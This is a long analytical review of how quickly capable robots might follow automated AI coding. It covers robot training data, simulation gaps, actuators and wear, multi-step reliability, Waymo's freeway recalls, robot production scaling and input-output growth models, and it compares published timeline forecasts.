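Working robots could also supply data. 100,000 robots running around the clock would record 100,000 years of data in a year. Goldberg favours having engineers first use conventional methods to make robots good enough for paid work, then having the robots collect data on the job. The supply of data would then depend on how many robots companies could build and sell.

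Robots may need far less data than that, however. Generalist AI's *GEN-1* reports an average success rate of 99% on tasks where earlier models reached 64%, with only an hour of robot data for each result. The company's earlier *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* had already declared robotics "no longer limited by data". That claim is too strong, because the 99% applies to simple tasks, and the company admits that some jobs need a higher rate.

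Videos filmed from a person's point of view are cheaper to collect than robot data. *EgoScale* (2026) found that real robots kept improving as such video increased to 20,000 hours. But each improvement needs much more video than the last. In one *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) test, going from 100 to 10,000 hours raised the success rate from 71.2% to 80%, or about 4.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching 99% would take about 200 million hours. AI researchers could help most by finding training methods that need less video.

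### Simulated contact

A robot could practise millions of times in simulation if simulated objects behaved like real ones. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) explains why they often don't. Simulators mostly treat objects as rigid and simplify their surfaces, because calculating how materials bend, grip and spring back would take too long. Real motors also produce different forces from simulated ones.

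These errors matter more for some skills than for others. Xiang, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation*, report that skills based mainly on an object's shape can sometimes move straight from simulation to a real robot, but skills that involve friction or slipping usually need a much more accurate simulation. *Beyond Binary* (2026) trained robots to handle objects by touch alone, but had to ignore sideways forces, one of the main signs that an object is about to slip, because the simulated forces were unreliable.

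An imperfect simulation can still be useful. *ConCent* (2026) describes a method that uses one real demonstration to correct the simulated contact, then keeps the robot's practice consistent with it. The resulting skills transferred more reliably to a real robot picking up and inserting parts. Xiang and colleagues also describe robots that turned objects in their fingers using sensors that detected only whether they were touching something.

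Better AI could write better simulators, and more computing power could run them in greater detail. But someone would still have to measure how a particular rubber fingertip grips cardboard, and measure it again once the rubber wears smooth. Simulation will probably replace most practice on real robots long before it replaces final tests on them.

### New skin and muscles

An average man can lift about 20 kg with each hand. According to Inference Magazine's essay, the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 can lift 9 kg, and a leading five-fingered hand from the company Shadow can lift 4 kg. Electric motors lose much of their usefulness when engineers shrink them to fit a finger, so stronger hands may need a different kind of actuator.

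The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is paying for research on such parts. Its programme page, *Robot Dexterity*, lists 26 funded teams and a budget of £94 million. A University of Cambridge team is developing a skin that senses temperature and force in three dimensions, and a University College London team is developing one that detects touch magnetically. The company Artimus Robotics makes artificial muscles that contract when electricity moves fluid inside a soft pouch. Another group is working on a rubbery material that contracts like a muscle, but it has so far needed a very high voltage.

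These projects take years. The University of Bristol, which works with Artimus, planned three years of research to produce a robot hand or gripper that other roboticists could evaluate. Turning such parts into products takes longer still, and ARIA is now looking for a partner to help with that step.

AI could suggest materials, decide where to put sensors and plan the wiring around them. Several ARIA teams are already trying to automate the design of robot hands. But AI models of new materials depend on data from real experiments, and someone has to make each prototype.

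Suppose a new robot finger takes four months to design, two to build and one to test. An AI that designed it instantly would cut each round from seven months to three, and ten rounds from nearly six years to two and a half. Testing many versions at once could reduce the number of rounds, if workshops could make enough prototypes. Any further speedup would have to come from faster building and testing.

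Robots may not need these inventions at first. A commenter on the Inference Magazine essay argued, much as Binder does, that a highly intelligent AI could operate existing machines. If they are right, slow progress on skin and muscles would mainly delay robots for care, blind repairs and other delicate work.

### Wear

A touch sensor that works in a demonstration may not survive "a month's intense use", according to Inference Magazine's essay. Xiang and colleagues warn that practising on real robots can quickly damage touch sensors. They prefer simple, durable sensors to complex ones that supply more detail.

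Some parts have to last much longer than a month. Elite Robots (2026), which supplied robot arms for Generalist AI's tests, says its arms run for an average of 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years, between failures. Testers can check that figure in much less time by running many arms at once. If failures happened at random, 300 arms running for six weeks without a failure would be strong evidence for it.

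But failures from wear depend on a part's age and aren't random, so a seal that always cracks in its third year would survive the six weeks in all 300 arms. Engineers can age parts faster by running them hotter or under heavier loads, but first they need to know that this causes the same kind of damage as normal use.

Companies can also sell a robot before they know how long every part lasts, and replace the parts on a schedule. Worn fingers would then make robots more expensive without delaying them. This is harder to justify for a part whose failure could injure someone.

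### Why 99% isn't enough

Small error rates matter because useful jobs have many steps. If a robot succeeds at each step with probability *p*, its chance of completing *n* steps without a mistake is *p*^*n*. At 99% per step, it would complete a 100-step job only about 37% of the time. To complete 99% of such jobs, it would have to succeed at 99.99% of steps.

A robot can make up most of the difference by correcting its mistakes. Suppose it retries once whenever it notices that a step has failed, and the second try also succeeds 99% of the time.

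| Share of mistakes the robot notices | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% |
| All | 99% |

A robot that detected 90% of its mistakes would barely benefit from unlimited retries, because the mistakes it missed would still ruin about one job in ten. The robot in *From Dialogue to Execution* (2026) treats a step as failed whenever it is unsure whether the step succeeded. This can waste a few attempts, but wrongly assuming success would make the robot continue a job it had already spoiled.

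One difficult step can also make an otherwise reliable job likely to fail. The same robot had a 30% chance of inserting a strawberry on each try and was allowed three tries per strawberry. Its estimated chance of finishing the whole job was 34% with two strawberries and 6% with six.

This arithmetic assumes that each step is as likely to succeed as the first. *LADDER* (2026), a simulated test in which robot arms make between one and ten pick-and-place moves, shows that this can be badly wrong. Specialist models succeeded 85.4% of the time with one move, 26.9% with two and never with five. If every move had succeeded 85.4% of the time, they would have completed two moves about 73% of the time and five about 45%. The models had trained mostly on single moves, and they coped poorly with longer instructions.

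The researchers then had a general-purpose model give the instructions one at a time, check each result and order retries. Success rose to 58.4% with two moves and 8.3% with five. Even with a perfect checker, which read the objects' positions directly from the simulator, success with five moves reached only 11.1%. Retries can correct accidental slips, but the robot often lacked the skill to reach or grasp the object, so it kept failing in the same way.

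GPT-6 Astra did much better when it controlled the arm through ready-made movement commands. It completed 62% of all the tasks this way, though the simulator gave it exact distances and it took far more time and money. More intelligence can therefore solve part of the reliability problem.

Measuring a robot's reliability doesn't have to take long. About 30,000 steps without a mistake would be good evidence of a 99.99% success rate, and a robot that took ten seconds per step would finish them in three and a half days. The rate of rare accidents that hurt people would take much longer to measure.

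### The case of driverless cars

In 1987 Brooks first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway, and in 2012 he rode on a California freeway in a forerunner of Waymo's robotaxis. Waymo didn't offer the public driverless freeway rides until November 2025. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Google had been aiming for such rides since it started the project in 2009. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master".

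Waymo has shown that its cars can be very safe on city streets. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries (about three instead of 58).

Showing this took a lot of driving. Human drivers have about one such crash every five million miles, so a self-driving car would have to go roughly 14 million miles without one to give good evidence that it was safer. Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that outsiders can check. The human crash rates exclude freeways, where Waymo has had more trouble.

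Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026. In June it recalled 3,871 cars after its cars had entered closed freeway zones at least 13 times, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). The cars returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), but the fixes weren't enough.

On 5 November three of Waymo's driverless cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

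Waymo then recalled about 4,500 cars. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that 11 cars had entered closed lanes since the start of October, three of them after Waymo had tightened its limits on freeway driving. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents. It was still working on a remedy when it filed the recall on 19 November. Waymo had already recalled cars because of how they handled flooded roads and stopped school buses. Most of the school bus violations that regulators are now examining happened after Waymo said it had fixed the problem, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

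A recall of this kind is usually a software update, which can reach the whole fleet quickly. Finding out whether the update works takes longer, because road crews arrange cones in many different ways and police officers give directions that aren't on any map.

Safety approval adds another delay. California will lift its freeway ban on Waymo robotaxis only after the company shows that its fixes work and the state has reviewed them, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). AI could help write the software and prepare the evidence. But regulators would still decide how much evidence was enough, and they have good reason to ask for more because Waymo's earlier fixes failed. Makers of robots that work close to people could face similar demands.

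Factory robots avoid many of these problems. A factory owner can fence off a robot, give it the same parts every day and let it stop whenever its confidence is low, whereas a car that stops in a freeway lane creates a new danger. Brooks adds that his company's warehouse robots need no remote operators because workers can grab them and push them in another direction. Most factory mistakes waste materials or time, so a company can start using a robot at a success rate that would be unacceptable on the road.

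In other ways, factory work is harder than driving. A robot that assembles machines has to touch things with the right force, while a car mostly has to avoid touching them. A robot meant for many jobs also needs many more skills than a car does. A home robot would face the difficulties of both driving and factory work, because it would handle objects in a cluttered place with people around.

Waymo's history suggests that rare situations can cause trouble long after average performance is good. It is a poor guide to how fast AI could develop a robot, because people did most of the research before today's general-purpose models existed.

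### Would Brooks's time scales still hold?

Brooks thinks people underestimate how long new technology takes because they confuse several time scales. In an August 2026 essay, he estimates that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then usually takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and hardware takes longer. Technologies that reshaped the world economy needed more than 50 years of widespread use to do so. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks gives the example of his own idea from 40 years ago, which took 30 years to start becoming practical and is now important for drones and mobile robots.

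A reader asked whether generative AI might shorten these periods to perhaps ten years. Brooks replied that this was the mistake of believing "this time is different", and that people had made the same mistake about his earlier examples. But humans did the research in those examples, so we can't tell from them how long it would take with millions of AI researchers.

Neural networks, one of his main examples, show which delays AI could remove. Researchers published the first model of a neuron in 1943, had a version close to today's by 1960 and made the breakthrough in image recognition in 2012. Over those decades, many people dismissed the idea and only a few kept working on it. Large numbers of automated researchers could have pursued it, but they couldn't have trained the 2012 network on a 1960 computer.

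Much of the hardware that robots need already exists, as teleoperation shows. Progress with existing hardware can be fast, as it was on Holson's household tasks, because the 10 to 20 years of laboratory research that Brooks describes are largely over for it.

His time scale is more plausible for artificial muscles and sensitive skin, which still need new materials and long tests. AI could shorten that research considerably, but probably not to a few months. Brooks's estimate of 20 years or more for widespread use depends on other things, including supply chains, customer support and businesses' willingness to change how they work. Faster research would do much less to speed those up.

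## How fast could robots be built in large numbers?

Factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). Production of other kinds of robots was far larger but growing more slowly.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
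| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The trend for humanoids is the least reliable, because it starts from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

The trend has roughly continued in 2026. The market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, which would mean output had doubled about every seven months since 2025. Most of the growth came from shops, theme parks and public transport. In factories and warehouses, humanoids are still mainly in pilot projects.

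Other counts of humanoid robot shipments differ widely. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a total that fits Counterpoint's figures for the first half of the year, but the head of a Chinese industry body said China alone had shipped more than 40,000 in those six months (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). The two counts probably include different machines.

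Companies can already build small, cheap robots quickly. The Chinese company PrimeBOT took two weeks to go from its 5,000th personal robot to its 10,000th, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. At that pace it would make about 130,000 a year. But these robots start at about $3,000 and serve as companions and assistants, so this pace doesn't show how fast a company could assemble robots fit for factory work.

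### A sudden jump in demand

Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots could suddenly do most manual jobs and nearly every employer wanted them. They look for past cases in which a shock forced manufacturers to make much more of a complex product.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.7 |
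| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0x | 4.65x | 4.7 |
| Small attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11x | 1.32x | 1.2 |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0x | 1.7x | 1.7 |

In the cases judged most comparable, the shock multiplied yearly growth by 1.4 to 2.2. Output of four-legged robots already grows about 2.3-fold a year, and the same multipliers would raise that to between 3.2-fold and five-fold, or a doubling every five to seven months. Output of robot arms and other established types would double every 10 to 16 months. In three years, yearly output of arms would rise from 570,000 to between 3 and 7 million, which may matter more for factories than the number of humanoids.

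The range leaves out drones at one end and synthetic rubber at the other, so the evidence spans a wider range. Robots that could replace workers would also be worth more to industry than any of these products. But wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks, and a peacetime robot boom might not have the benefit of such orders.

### Gearboxes and factories

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. A humanoid of the kind Denain and Rivière studied needs six planetary reducers, mainly for joints that bear a lot of weight, and four cycloidal reducers. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so the supply of each type limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year.

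Both calculations assume that every reducer goes into a humanoid, but other industries use them too, so the real limit today is lower. Even so, 500,000 humanoids is about 30 times the output of 2025. If output kept doubling every six months, it would reach the limit in 2028.

More dexterous robots would reach the limit on reducer supply sooner. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and a design that complex could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. Robots with simple grippers, like those that did most of Holson's household tasks, would avoid the problem. Other parts would limit production less. The supply of torque sensors and precise position sensors would allow 1.25 million humanoids a year, and cameras are so plentiful that a million robots would use less than 0.1% of them.

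Manufacturers can expand the supply of reducers much more easily than that of advanced chips, because reducers need micrometre rather than nanometre precision and can be made without clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 even without a jump in demand. If demand does jump, they think output could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

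Companies would also need new factories. If money is not a constraint, building one takes six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although an American carmaker can convert an existing plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, some 40,000 construction workers, and between 40,000 and 120,000 people to run the plants. These numbers are small for an industry of that size, but they are based on the planned output of one American factory, RoboFab, which was making at most 500 robots a year against a target of 10,000.

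Denain and Rivière then imagine that the jump in demand comes at the end of 2027, when humanoid output has reached about 200,000 a year. Output in the third quarter of 2026 was at an annual rate of 64,000, so it would have to double about every ten months, which is slower than it has been growing. Companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. They think output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

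Denain and Rivière's wartime comparisons alone gave 10 to 30 million. The lower range is more credible because it allows for the time needed to build factories and expand the supply of reducers. But it assumes that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the whole build-out. Denain and Rivière deliberately leave out robots that help make robots, and AI that plans the work better than people could.

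### Robots that build robots

Forethought describes three stages that might follow without that restriction. In the first, AI directs human workers, perhaps by watching them through a phone or headset and telling them how to work better. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, with a factor of two from more productive workers, three from better-run firms and two from office workers moving to manual jobs.

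Tenfold is probably too high. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average, but they often have better machines too, and advice from an AI wouldn't supply those. Doubling the number of workers wouldn't double output either if they shared the same equipment.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. One factory would make motors, another would make the machines that cut the gears, and together they could reproduce the whole set, so no single robot would have to copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build things. Forethought suggests that the number of these machines could double in days or weeks, since populations of fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. The comparison shows that such speeds are physically possible, but not how to build the machines or how long it would take to invent them.

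Forethought uses two methods to estimate a doubling time of around a year at the start of the second stage. Both assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to run it.

The first route compares what factories produce with what they are worth. A factory worth $1 billion that adds $500 million of value a year would take two years to produce its own worth. In general:

doubling time = value of the equipment and buildings / value added per year

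Forethought's page prints this fraction upside down, though the calculation itself has it the right way up. The page also gives US manufacturing's capital as $5.4 billion and its value added as $2.6 billion, but both amounts must be in trillions. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* (2026), a table from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts manufacturing's value added in 2022 at $2.67 trillion. *U.S. Manufacturing Economy*, from the US standards agency NIST, values the industry's equipment at $1.8 trillion, its structures at $2 trillion and its intellectual property at $1.9 trillion.

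With all three kinds of capital, the official data give 2.1 years, close to Forethought's result. Leaving out intellectual property, which robots wouldn't need to build again, gives 1.4 years. Forethought expects better management by AI to cut the time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. However, the calculation covers only manufacturing. Factories also need ore, electricity and roads, and the equipment that supplies those has to double as well.

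The second route is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, controlled by an AI that made it twice as productive per hour as the average worker, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Forethought puts the doubling time at about a year rather than five months, because the price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. A manufacturer might spread that cost over ten years of production. If the number of robots had to double in a year, the new factories would have to recover their cost in that year, and each robot would bear ten times as much of it. Allowing for this raises the doubling time to one to two years, and cheaper planning and design by AI lowers it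 to about a year.

Forethought calls the work a rough research note. Its main text gives a doubling time "on the order of a year", but the appendix ends with "a few years". For comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

The pace could then increase as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought looked at how quickly costs have fallen in other industries and expects the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first doubling takes a year. Nine doublings, a 512-fold increase, would then take a little over five years, instead of nine years at a constant growth rate. This assumes mines, power stations and buildings become cheaper as fast as robots do.

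### What input-output tables add

Binder's calculation includes the mines and power stations. It combines US input-output tables, which record purchases between industries, with data on the equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out.

An invented economy with two industries, machines and steel, shows how the method works. To make $1 worth of machines a year, a factory needs $1 worth of machines and uses up 50 cents' worth of steel. To make $1 worth of steel a year, a steelworks needs $2 worth of machines. Robots that cost nothing do all the work.

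Suppose the economy has $200 billion of machines, split equally between the two industries. The factories make $100 billion of new machines a year, and the steelworks make exactly the $50 billion of steel the factories need. If a tenth of all machines wear out each year, $20 billion of the new ones are replacements and $80 billion are additions, so the economy grows at a rate of 40% a year. Since new machines start work at once, growth compounds continuously, and the economy doubles in ln 2 / 0.4, or about 1.7 years.

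Growth depends on the balance between the industries. If the steelworks had only a quarter of the machines, they would make enough steel for $50 billion of new machines a year, so two thirds of the factories' capacity would be idle. Growth would fall to 15% until the economy had built more steelworks.

With many industries, the same bookkeeping becomes a matrix equation:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

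Here *x* lists the output of every industry. *Ax* is what the industries use up, *Dx* replaces what wears out, and *gBx* is the new equipment they need to grow at the rate *g*. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest growth rate that all the industries can sustain together. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates this rate for 398 American industries, plus one that makes robots and one that runs the computers controlling them.

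The table gives the resulting doubling times in years. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Equipment used as much as today | Day and night, with normal downtime | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and fuel equipment costs twice as much | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| New buildings and equipment take time to come into use | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
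| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, which gives his figure of roughly a year. Similar calculations for 18 rich countries averaged 1.3 years after he excluded Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data were unreliable. The last row matters most for a real economy, since people would want to live better as well as build factories.

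Today's economy grows far more slowly because it would have nobody to staff extra factories. People therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

Binder's calculation assumes that production methods stay as they were in 2017. This is cautious in one way, because a mine without workers needs no canteen, offices or payroll software, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that growth would be faster without them. But the calculation also assumes that robots can do all the work, which is generous. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented, fairly, that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is.

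### Paying for itself in six weeks

Binder also calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaced labour worth $30 an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year would do about $263,000 worth of work and pay for itself in six weeks. At a quarter of a person's speed, that would take about 24 weeks.

The two-industry economy shows why the number of robots couldn't double every six weeks. Suppose its $200 billion of machines need $4 billion of robots to run them. If the machine factories made nothing but robots, they could double the number of robots in about two weeks. But the new robots would have no machines to run and no steel to work with, so output wouldn't rise. To double output, the economy still has to double its $200 billion of machines. Including the cost of the robots lowers the economy's growth rate only from 40% to 39%.

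Binder's full calculation supports the same conclusion. Making robots accounts for just 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy he models. If robots and the computing power needed to replace workers both cost ten times as much, that economy's doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 2.1.

The six-week figure also depends on today's wages. Labour is worth $30 an hour because workers are scarce relative to the machines and jobs available. If large numbers of robots reduced that to $3, a robot would take more than a year to pay for itself. A short payback time therefore indicates how eagerly companies would buy the first robots, but not how fast the whole economy could grow.

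### Why the first doubling takes longest

Even with perfect robots, today's US economy couldn't immediately start doubling every year, because it has the wrong mix of industries and, above all, too little machinery. Like the two-industry economy with too few steelworks, it would first have to build up whatever was in short supply.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* models this transition while holding people's consumption at its present level. It uses the output of utilities, chiefly electricity, as a stand-in for the size of the economy, because every industry needs energy. In the model, machinery and metal production double within months. Utility output takes 4.3 years to double if equipment runs the same hours as today, and 2.4 years if it runs day and night. The next doubling takes less than two years in both cases.

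With construction delays and a realistic amount of saving, the first doubling takes four to five years. For example, if society reinvested half its output and new equipment took six months on average to come into use, utilities would double in 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later.

A simpler calculation suggests that the transition could start with a small investment. If investors put 13% of national output into a separate automated economy each year, total output would double in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, it would take about twelve years. Investing 130 times less only a little more than doubles the time because the automated economy soon grows mainly by reinvesting its own output.

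Binder's model assumes an all-knowing planner who directs every investment to the right place from the first day. Real investors would hesitate, build too much of some things and run short of others. In the model's favour, companies would probably start shifting towards robots and automated factories before AI could do everything.

### Mines, chips and missing skills

Production could double every year even if each factory takes two years to build, because companies can build many factories at once. Construction time still slows growth, since the steel and machines in a half-built factory produce nothing. In Binder's model, an average wait of two years for buildings lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 years to 1.4. Because builders add materials gradually, an average wait of two years corresponds to about four years of construction.

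Mines are slower because exploring a site and showing that it is worth mining can take more than ten years, with another four or so for planning and construction. If output doubles every year and a mine takes three years to build, mining companies have to plan for eight times today's demand. They could do that at known deposits, but searching for new ones ten years ahead would mean planning for a thousandfold increase.

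Ore also gets poorer as companies use up the best deposits. Binder estimates that copper mines in an economy ten times today's size would need about 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne, although aluminium could replace copper in most wiring. Mining makes up about 1% of economic output, so poorer ores would slow growth only slightly.

Energy is a bigger constraint. Building an economy four times as large with today's methods would use up most of the world's oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. Running everything on solar power with four hours of battery storage would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 years to 1.5, and nuclear power would lengthen it to 1.4. A reader objected that four hours of storage isn't nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, so the solar figure is too optimistic.

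Another reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* expected advanced chips to be the main bottleneck, since chip factories are extremely complex and take years to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of all the equipment required and that expanding the chip industry could make up for its long lead times, but he admitted that he hadn't studied it in detail. His result depends on one server being able to replace more than a hundred workers, a figure based on an estimate of the brain's computing power that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. He accepts that growth could be much slower if AI needed a thousand times as much computing power as he assumes, at least until AI became cheaper to run.

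Some tasks might resist automation. The economists Jones and Tonetti call these "weak links". When every task is necessary, the ones that improve most slowly limit total output. Binder responds that workers freed from other tasks could do the ones that still need people. If people were still needed for one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before running out of workers, and by then AI would probably have learned that task too.

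The sum is right but assumes that workers are interchangeable. If the missing task is repairing machines by touch in cramped spaces, a former accountant can't simply take over from a mechanic, even with an AI giving instructions. Training millions of people would take years, and the delay would come at the start, when the economy is already growing most slowly.

Trammell and Korinek, also economists, find that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate even if humans still did the research. This is compatible with the argument about weak links, because full automation leaves none. The dispute is over how long the last ones will take to automate.

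### Rules and customers

Governments could also slow robot production. Binder doubts they could stop an industrial explosion for long, because any state or country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer and stronger than those that banned them. He makes a similar point about companies that are slow to adopt new technology. He argues that a few years' delay is "a rounding error", since nobody knows whether general AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

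That may be true of whether the explosion will ever happen, but a delay of a few years could double the wait between general AI and robots. A country that wanted to permit robots would still have to approve sites, power lines and mines, and people living nearby might object.

A lack of buyers probably wouldn't stop the economy's first few doublings. Binder calculates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. Many of those people couldn't pay, though, especially if robots had taken their jobs. Governments might give them money, or the growth might go into data centres and weapons, which rival countries could want in almost unlimited amounts.

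### How the estimates fit together

Epoch AI's estimates, which look much more cautious than Binder's or Forethought's, measure something different. Denain and Rivière estimate how many humanoids factories would make per year. Going from 200,000 a year to between 5 and 10 million in three years means doubling every six to eight months, which is faster than the yearly doubling in the other two analyses. A small industry can grow that quickly by taking parts, workers and electricity from the rest of the economy, but an economy that is doubling as a whole has no such outside source.

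The robot totals are also similar. If production grows steadily to 5 to 10 million a year over the three years, it would yield about 4 to 8 million humanoids in total. Another year of growth at the same rate would bring the total to between 13 and 28 million. In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year. His figure assumes that equipment runs day and night and leaves out construction delays, so the real number would probably be lower.

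A robot build-out run by people and one run by AI would plausibly look alike at first, because there would be too few robots to build many factories and both would depend on the machine tools and gearboxes that already exist. Better planning by AI might save months, but a new plant would still have to be built before it could make anything. The estimates would diverge later, once there were enough robots to do most of the construction.

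Binder assumes that a robot working around the clock replaces about four people, so even an early fleet of 20 million robots could do the work of 80 million people, or about half the American workforce. If the robots worked at a quarter of human speed, they would replace only 20 million people.

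## How long after automated coding are capable robots expected?

Published estimates of the delay between advanced AI and capable robots range from zero to half a century, partly because they measure different things. Almost none measure from the arrival of automated coding, and their endpoints vary from one useful robot to more robots than people.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* gives the most precise timetable, with factories making a million robots a month less than two years after the superhuman coder arrives. The blog Second Thoughts expects capable robots "a few years at most" after AI can handle most knowledge work, which is a later starting point. A reader noted that the blog's definition of general AI depends on this forecast, so slow progress in robotics would also delay general AI under that definition.

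In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Lee debated when AI could sustain itself if every person died. This is a much more demanding milestone. AI would have to run and repair the mines, power stations, chip factories and robots it depends on, and build more of them.

*Android Dreams* (2025) is a scenario by someone who built AI for robots at Tesla. The author's announcement, quoted in *AI for robots future predictions*, puts embodied general intelligence ("EGI") in 2031 and the point when robots outnumber people in 2045.

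UnHerd's *Why people hate humanoid robots* (2026) reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic predicted two-legged robots will start doing useful work alongside tradespeople by April 2028. In Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, expects that in under two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. In 2024, the engineer leading AI at 1X, which makes the home robot NEO, argued that general AI and capable robots would arrive at roughly the same time.

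| Forecaster | Clock starts | Clock stops | Wait | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1X's head of AI | General AI | General-purpose robots | About zero | Both need the same software advances |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman coder | A million new robots a month | 21 months | Superintelligence designs robots and runs factories |
| Clark, in UnHerd | May 2026 | Useful work with tradespeople | Under 2 years | General intelligence would make up for some flaws |
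| Gajewski, in Hindustan Times | Late 2026 | A robot that assembles copies of itself | Under 2 years | AI can already plan the steps |
| Second Thoughts | AI for most knowledge work | Highly capable robots | A few years at most | Faster software research and more investment |
| Cotra, in Cotra and Lee | 2026 | AI that needs no people | Probably within 10 years | Robots mainly lack intelligence |
| Lee, in Cotra and Lee | A robot as capable as a person | 100 million robots or more | 10–20 years | Cost, repairs and factories |
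| Lee, in Cotra and Lee | 2026 | AI that needs no people | Median 50 years | The last few tasks are scattered and hard |
| *Android Dreams* | Embodied general intelligence | More robots than people | 14 years | Robotics is the hardest part of AI |

Forecasts that count from the present include the time it takes AI to improve. If the automated coder arrived at the end of 2027, the robots Clark forecasts would begin work four months later, Cotra's ten-year forecast period would end less than nine years later, and Lee's median would fall almost half a century after that date.

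### The 21 months in AI 2027

In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence in December, according to the AI Futures Project's table of milestones. During 2028, the United States and China set up special economic zones with few regulations, and investors put in trillions of dollars. The AI designs the robots and factories and directs human workers through phones and augmented reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones are making a million robots a month.

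The 21 months therefore consist of nine months of AI research and a year of building factories. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains that the research comes first because *AI 2027* rejects the view that computing power will limit AI progress, so a superintelligence already exists when the slow work of building factories begins. Sceptics expect computing power to limit AI progress, and factory construction and regulation to limit automation. If both limits hold, AI and the economy improve each other slowly over decades.

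The first nine months could easily take much longer. Lifland's estimates imply a 40% chance that going from the automated coder to superintelligence takes at least three years. If robots had to wait for superintelligence, the scenario's year of factory building would in those cases end at least four years after the automated coder.

The same team doesn't seem to think capable robots would have to wait for superintelligence. Its 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a proposal, not a forecast. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China agree in the scenario to delay superintelligence until 2040, but the economy still roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

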